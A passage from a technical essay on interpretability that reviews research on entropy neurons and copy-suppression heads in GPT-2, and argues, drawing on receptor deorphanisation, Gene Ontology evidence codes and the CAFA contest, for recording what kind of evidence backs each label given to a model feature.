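The team then looked for part of what activates neuron 2378 by giving the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row. Models usually become very confident during the second copy because induction heads let them continue the repeated text. When the team held the neuron at its average level from the first copy, the output's entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%. Disabling the three strongest induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy. The neuron therefore responds at least partly to the induction heads and limits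 the confidence they produce.

Later studies support the mechanism but indicate a narrower role for the neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-2's variable divisors with constants and trained the models further to work without them. This is a permanent version of the freezing test. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium affected the loss in the original model but not in the altered one. Further training with the variable divisors left in place reduced the neurons' effect but did not eliminate it. The altered model was overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons explains the whole difference.

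*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect which answer a model gives. The prompts state something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in the language model Phi-1.5 made it copy the false answer slightly more often. Where it had previously given neither the true nor the false answer, it switched to the false one on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. Where it had given the answer it learned in training, the figures were only 0.4% and 0.2%.

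Reduced confidence alone cannot explain these changes, because the model always chose the most probable token, and dividing every logit by the same number cannot change which token that is. The cause might be the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits, or constants that the model adds after the division. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons, so a search for large weights would have missed them.

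Other sources of confidence remain unexplained. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, before and after developers turn a base model into an assistant, so these neurons can't explain why the two models differ in confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that research on entropy neurons concerns token probabilities, not how a model computes the confidence it states in words.

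### Negative heads and copy suppression

In the name task, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, that lower the score of the right name. The team replaced only what each head sends directly to the logits with its output on a sentence with unrelated names. For these two heads, the replacement increased the model's preference for the right name. The team called them negative name movers and speculated that these heads help the model hedge, but the name task could not show what they do on other text.

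In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues therefore studied the layer 10 head on ordinary web text. They ablated it and looked at the 5% of predictions where it mattered most. In 80% of the cases they sampled, three things happened:

1. Earlier parts of the model predicted a word that had already appeared in the text.
2. The head attended to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head lowered the word's logit.

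For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, other heads copy the right name, so the same behaviour lowers the logit for the right answer.

The team then checked this account against the head's weights. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. They multiplied the output weights with the model's embedding and unembedding to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head would lower most. They did a similar calculation for attention, assuming that the model was predicting a particular token. For 95.72% of tokens, the head would attend most strongly to an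 earlier copy of that token.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent tokens at its input and its output, so the head might attend to any token that resembles the current one. To check this, the team repeated the attention calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which supports the idea that the head responds to predictions.

The decisive test was an ablation that removed everything except the proposed mechanism. It let the head respond only to earlier tokens among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly, and only by lowering the logits of those same tokens. The team measured how much of the head's effect remained:

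share explained = 1 − D(only the mechanism kept) / D(whole head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered output probabilities are from the originals. If ablating the whole head gives a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only the mechanism gives 0.023, the mechanism would explain 77% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% in the 1% of predictions where the head mattered most. Unlike an ordinary knockout, this test measures how much of the head's direct effect on the output one proposed job can explain.

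About a quarter of the effect remained unexplained. The team also could not say exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token, or why models develop such heads. Removing the head's direct effect makes GPT-2 underconfident instead of overconfident, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. But the head might have developed to correct naive copying, with better calibration as a by-product.

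*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a competing label for both negative heads. Earlier work had suggested that they help GPT-2 recall facts by suppressing false statements. On 10,000 prompts that each stated a falsehood, strengthening the heads' attention to it tenfold raised GPT-2's correct answers from 412 to 5,274. But when the prompts stated the truth, the same change lowered its accuracy to below 70%. The heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. Telling the two labels apart required testing prompts where they predict different results.

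*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests three Pythia models on the name task throughout training and compares when copying and suppression develop. Early in training, the models usually choose the repeated name, which is wrong, even while their general predictions improve. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy falls to 32%, below the 50% expected by chance. Some heads already copy the repeated name at this point, but the head that suppresses it most in the finished model gives it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that share is 85%.

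To test whether the missing suppression was responsible, Dahiya and Blondin put that head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the early and finished models' preferences for the right name. The corresponding test in genetics is a rescue experiment, in which biologists restore a working gene to a mutant and see whether the trait returns to normal. The results fit the idea that suppression develops to correct earlier copying, but the order of events doesn't prove it. These heads help with the name task, whereas GPT-2's negative heads hinder it, so the two kinds of head may not use the same mechanism.

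Correcting an earlier mistake can't be the only reason copy suppression develops. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a similar head in a small model that sorts lists. In that model, the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output.

### Biological strategies and reading weights

All three cases include steps that resemble the main biological strategies, though none of the researchers set out to follow biology. The table matches their tests to these strategies, but the matches are inferences.

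| Strategy | Dense features | Entropy neurons | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for triggers | Correlations with position and part of speech | Activation on repeated text | Ordinary text where the head matters most |
| Knockout | Removing directions and retraining the SAE | Ablation with normalisation frozen | Ablation of all but the proposed mechanism |
| Comparison | Opposite pairs also found in GPT-2 | Similar neurons in four other model families | Similar heads in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, Pythia |
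| Reading weights | First letters of promoted tokens | Overlap with the near-null space | Attention and output weights |

Biologists have only a partial equivalent of reading weights. They can predict a protein's shape from its gene, but they can't calculate the protein's effect on every other molecule in the cell. For one attention head in GPT-2, a few matrix multiplications show how attending to any of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary changes the logit of every token, which comes to about 2.5 billion numbers. Testing the head on ordinary text would never cover so many combinations.

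The result of a calculation from weights still depends on which steps it includes. A direct projection onto the vocabulary suggests that entropy neurons do almost nothing, because it leaves out the change in normalisation. For the layer 10 head, the calculations showed what would happen if the model were predicting a single token and the head attended to only one position. The team needed ordinary text to measure how often such conditions occur and how much of the head's effect they explain.

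Reading weights also worked best where few steps separated the part from the output. Entropy neurons are in the last layer of their models, the alphabet features are in Gemma's last layer (layer 25), and most of the layer 10 head's effect on the loss goes directly to the logits. The context-binding features are in the middle of the network, where many later layers can change their effect. Researchers had to steer the model to learn anything about what those features do.

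## How much evidence a functional label needs

Entropy neurons and negative heads have well-supported labels because several groups tested them in different ways. Most SAE features have only a short description written by a language model. These labels can look much the same in a list, so readers need to know the evidence for each. Biologists record this kind of evidence for receptors and genes, though some of their rules are much stricter than others.

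### When a receptor stops being an orphan

A committee of the International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology decides when a receptor officially has a known ligand. *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. LXXXVIII. G Protein-Coupled Receptor List* (Davenport, Alexander and colleagues, 2013) sets out the committee's minimum rule. At least two independent research groups must show in refereed papers that the ligand activates the receptor, and the ligand must be potent enough for its supposed role in the body.

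The rule does not set a minimum potency. The committee accepted lactate as the ligand of one receptor although it acts only at millimolar concentrations, about a million times the average EC50 of the body's peptide ligands. Lactate is a plausible ligand because blood normally contains about that much of it. Two related receptors respond to nicotinic acid, and the whole family was once named after it, but the committee dropped the name because nicotinic acid is a surrogate ligand.

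Alexander, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CXXII*, considered 67 orphan receptors from class A, the largest class of G protein-coupled receptors. They set aside those with no proposed endogenous ligand and applied a longer checklist to the rest. At least three experts reviewed each remaining receptor, and none reviewed a receptor on which they had published original research. Besides replication and potency, the experts considered whether the ligand has any effect on cells without the receptor, whether blocking drugs stop its effect, and what happens when the receptor's gene changes. They wanted direct evidence of binding but did not require it, because it is often hard to obtain.

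One especially hard requirement was that blocking the enzymes that make or break down a ligand should change the receptor's signalling. This test separates ligands that activate the receptor in the body from those that do so only in a dish.

| Status in May 2026 | Receptors |
|---|---|
| No known endogenous agonist (a ligand that activates the receptor) | 25 |
| At least one candidate, but the pairing needs validation | 32 |
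| Plausible grounds for ending orphan status | 10 |

Alexander and colleagues list six of the 25 as having no clear pharmacology and no reported effect of disabling the gene. One of the six, GPR153, may not belong there, because their own table lists reduced inflammatory signalling as an effect of disrupting its gene.

The ten best cases also vary in strength. Two groups reported in 2011 that a cholesterol derivative activates GPR183, with EC50 values of 1 to 2 nM. Changing the level of an enzyme that helps make this derivative also changed the receptor's signalling. Several groups confirmed that 9-HODE, a fatty acid derivative, activates GPR132, but its EC50 is about 2,500 nM and the plasma of healthy rats contains only 58 nM. That concentration would produce about 2% of the maximum response, by the Hill equation with n = 1. Inflamed tissue contains more 9-HODE, so the pairing may matter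 mainly there.

Nine of the ten already had a candidate ligand in the 2013 list, although the one listed for GPR132 was different. Confirmation can therefore come long after the first report, and some candidates fail. Obestatin was once proposed as a ligand for GPR39, but its discoverers could not reproduce their own result.

Alexander and colleagues also question whether every receptor needs a ligand. GPR50, for example, can attach to a melatonin receptor and inhibit it. If a catalogue describes receptors only by their ligands, GPR50 will look unexplained even if inhibiting the melatonin receptor is its main role.

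### Evidence codes for genes

Curators of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene functions, accept much weaker evidence than the pharmacologists do, but they record what kind it is. Each annotation links a gene to a term such as "DNA replication" and includes an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* lists more than twenty, including these:

| Code | Basis of the annotation |
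|---|---|
| IDA | A direct assay, such as a measurement of where the protein is in the cell |
| IMP | The phenotype of a mutant |
| IGI | A genetic interaction |
| HMP | The phenotype of a mutant in a high-throughput experiment |
| IBA | A function inferred from an ancestral gene in a family tree |
| ISS | Similarity in sequence or structure |
| IEA | An automatic method, with no manual review of the annotation |

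The narcoleptic mice, for example, would support an IMP annotation linking the orexin gene to sleep. Curators can trace an IBA annotation, but generally not an IEA annotation, back to the experiments behind it.

The codes record the kind of evidence, and the Gene Ontology Consortium's wiki version of the guide warns against treating them as a measure of quality. A careful comparison of sequences may be more reliable evidence than a mutant with an unnoticed second defect. Many of the fly lines discarded in the screen by Rocha and colleagues had a second defect.

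Most Gene Ontology annotations are made automatically. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation* counted 126 million annotations in about 2013. Curators had made 1.1 million of these, less than 1%.

PomBase, the database for fission yeast, uses the same vocabulary to decide which genes are unknown. It counts a gene as unknown if it is not annotated to any of a set of broad biological processes, such as DNA replication (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026, *PomBase in 2026*). In December 2025, 616 of 5,058 protein-coding genes were unknown, down from 618 about two years earlier. Of the 616, 123 have counterparts in humans and other mammals.

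The rule concerns processes because, as Rutherford, Lera-Ramírez and Wood point out in *PomBase* (2024), cells use the same chemical activities in many different processes. Biologists may also know which process a protein complex carries out without knowing what each member does. After Replogle and colleagues placed C7orf26 in the Integrator complex, for example, biologists knew what the complex did but not what C7orf26 did within it. PomBase would count such a gene as known, so "known" means only that biologists have some idea where to look further.

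PomBase also lists activities that must exist in fission yeast but have no known gene. One of them, an enzyme activity that breaks down a nitrogen compound, has been on record for more than 40 years. Interpretability researchers could keep a similar list of steps that a model evidently carries out but that no known component explains.

### Wrong labels and blind tests

When software copies labels between similar proteins, errors can spread. Suppose laboratory tests show that protein A is an enzyme that oxidises substance X. The software gives protein B the same label because it resembles A, then gives it to protein C because it resembles B. The database now has three matching entries based on one experiment. If C actually oxidises substance Y, its label is wrong, although the broader label "oxidises something" would have been right.

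*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) studied such errors in four public databases. According to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*, the study found that in some major databases, the average share of wrong labels ranged from 5 to 63% across six large groups of related enzymes. The wrong labels were usually more specific than the evidence allowed.

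The problem can be worse. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) tested 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes in the laboratory and estimated that at least 78% of the class might have the wrong label. This shows how far a label can spread without anyone testing it, though one class is not enough to estimate the error rate for whole databases.

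Biologists test prediction methods in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). As *LAFA* describes, contestants receive protein sequences and predict their Gene Ontology terms. The organisers then wait for new annotations to accumulate and score the predictions against them. Contestants cannot fit their methods to the new annotations, which are not available when they make their predictions.

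One of the main scores, F_max, combines precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each method gives its predictions a confidence level, and F_max is the highest F at any confidence cutoff. With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, F is 0.62. Because the answers are incomplete, a correct prediction counts as an error if biologists have not yet confirmed the function.

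The fourth contest compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins and allowed five years for new annotations. *On the state of protein function prediction* reports clear progress since the second contest but weaker results for proteins that already had some experimental annotations. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, found that accuracy in the fifth contest was higher than that of all earlier methods. They still see a need for methods that make better use of what biologists already know about a protein.

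### What a feature's score certifies

Public catalogues of features record much of what a researcher needs to test a label, but they don't always record a test. Neuronpedia's *PYTHIA-70M-DEDUPED · 0-MLP-SM · 28321* describes one feature in the first layer of a small language model and labels it "references to a specific protein receptor in scientific and medical contexts". The entry lists the SAE, the text collection and the model that wrote the label, GPT-4o mini. As displayed, it had no score and no activating passages, although the listed density of 0.005% implies that the feature was active on about 210 of the 4.2 million tokens sampled. The tokens that the feature promotes most, such as "LEY" and "artist", have no obvious connection with receptors.

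This label is the counterpart of an IEA annotation. A score would strengthen the evidence about what triggers the feature, but not about the feature's effect. Heap and colleagues also found that even features from randomly initialized transformers can score highly.

Having language models both write and grade labels is less risky when the grader's predictions are scored against measured activations. If the grader misinterprets a label, its predictions usually fail and the score falls. But the writer and the grader may interpret a phrase in the same unusual way. If both take "legal Latin" to include everyday expressions such as "ad hoc", the label will score well even though it misleads human readers. Using a different model as the grader and having people check a few labels would help reveal this.

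The risk is greater when the grader judges something nobody has measured, such as whether a trigger and an effect are plausibly related, because a shared bias then raises the score directly. The functional score in DAFI is such a judgment, so the comparison with a second model and with human raters mattered.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to one of three levels of causal evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate the levels with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

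1. **Association.** A feature tends to be active when the model refuses. This shows that a researcher can predict refusal from the feature.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. This shows that the feature can influence refusal.
3. **Counterfactual.** The model complied with one particular request, but would have refused it if the feature had been more active.

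Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Label scores are first-level evidence, because they show only that a description predicts activation. Ablation and steering are second-level evidence, because they test whether changing the feature changes the behaviour. Even a successful intervention does not show that the feature is the only route to the behaviour. For example, backup name mover heads can partly compensate when the main name mover heads are ablated.

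Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, as when a paper called the components found by an intervention "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to loose terminology rather than unreliable findings.

Their view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too pessimistic for changes to activations. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with only one activation changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. The result still depends on what the researcher holds fixed. For instance, entropy neurons seem to do almost nothing if the divisor in the final normalisation is held constant. The result also doesn't show whether the changed feature represents refusal or something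 that usually accompanies it.

### Features with an outside catalogue

For models trained on gene activity, researchers can compare features with knowledge biologists gathered independently. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, whose tokens stand for a cell's genes instead of words.

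For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and searched five databases, including the Gene Ontology, for terms that these genes shared. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 genes have the term "DNA replication". A random set of 20 genes would contain one of them on average, and eight or more about twice in a million tries. A feature with eight such genes would therefore match the term, after a correction for the number of terms tested.

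In Geneformer, 52.4% of 82,525 features matched at least one term, compared with 31.0% of 24,527 in scGPT. The share ranged from 29 to 59% across the layers of the two models. The databases are incomplete, so the unmatched features may still be meaningful. Between 95 and 98.5% of the unmatched Geneformer features that Kendiukhov examined tended to be active together with matched ones. But this is weak evidence of a biological role, because each layer had only 6 to 12 groups of co-active features, and these covered nearly all the features in the layer.

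A match describes only what activates a feature, so Kendiukhov also tested how features affect the model's output. For 50 well-matched Geneformer features, ablation changed the output more for genes with the matching term than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. In scGPT the factor was 0.98, so the effect was about the same for both groups of genes. The scGPT test may have missed real effects, because the original gene activity levels were unavailable and Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same value.

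A third test concerned transcription factors, which control other genes. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which biologists had silenced particular genes. Silencing altered at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But the altered features matched the genes a transcription factor is known to control for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the SAE on more kinds of cells raised this to 5, though some of the original 3 no longer matched. The databases list only some of the genes each factor controls, so the test may underestimate the model. Still, a feature labelled "cell division" may respond to the right genes, and even affect them in the model's output, without representing how cells control division.

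### An evidence code for features

None of these sources proposes evidence codes for SAE features, so the following scheme is inferred from their practices. A record could list tests of what activates a component separately from tests of what the component affects, followed by controls and replications. The table applies this scheme to three components.

| Component | Trigger | Effect | Control | Replication |
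|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Protein receptor" feature in Pythia 70M | Automatic label, no score | Promoted tokens calculated from weights | None recorded | None recorded |
| "Can't" feature in Qwen3-4B | New sentences written to test the label | None recorded | No activation on "won't" or "don't" | None recorded |
| Copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small | Ordinary text and attention weights | Ablation of everything but the proposed mechanism, which explained 76.9% of the effect | Attention calculation repeated with the current token instead of the predicted one | Similar heads in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, Pythia |

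Replication needs a definition. The pharmacologists' checklist includes whether the second laboratory obtained its cells and DNA independently. Rerunning the same code on the same SAE would mainly catch calculation mistakes. Repeating the experiment with an independently trained SAE would test whether the feature depends on one dictionary, and repeating it in another language model would test whether the label applies more widely. The record should also state whether a label comes from a test of that feature or from a match with another feature. Otherwise, labels could spread between SAEs as they do between proteins.

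Failed tests belong in the record too. *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2025/26* lists no endogenous ligand for GPR3 and notes that later studies did not replicate a report of one. This keeps other researchers from relying on the original report without knowing about the failures.

### The cost of testing millions of features

People can't review millions of features this carefully, but automated tests are much faster. At ten minutes each, a million features would take one person about 83 working years. Ablating each feature in 64 contexts takes 64 million runs, or about 18 hours at 1,000 runs a second, and a matched control for each ablation would double that.

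The Gene Ontology shows that a catalogue can be useful even when curators have reviewed less than 1% of its entries, as long as users can tell which entries have been reviewed. Researchers could likewise reserve the demanding tests for neural network features that an important claim depends on.

Researchers could also estimate the error rate of a whole catalogue of labels from a random sample. If careful tests of 400 randomly chosen features showed that 20% of their labels were wrong, the rate for the catalogue would probably be between 16% and 24%. Users would then know how much to trust an untested label, though not which of the untested labels were wrong. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* similarly assesses all of a genome's annotations together, as a complement to scoring individual proteins.

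A blind contest would be easier to run for features than for proteins. Organisers could ablate a set of features in secret, and contestants would predict the resulting changes from the features' labels. The organisers would have complete answers for the chosen measurements without waiting years.

Some researchers object to the standard itself rather than the effort of meeting it. Joshi and colleagues discuss the view of Neel Nanda and others that interpretability methods should be judged by how well they work on practical test tasks. On this view, a label that helps with such a task needs no further justification. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions, citing classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

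The amount of evidence a label needs depends on how it will be used. Someone searching a large collection for medical texts can check the results directly, so an automatic label may be all they need. An auditor who concludes that a model is honest because its "deception" feature stayed inactive needs to know how often that feature is inactive when the model does deceive, which the label's score does not measure.
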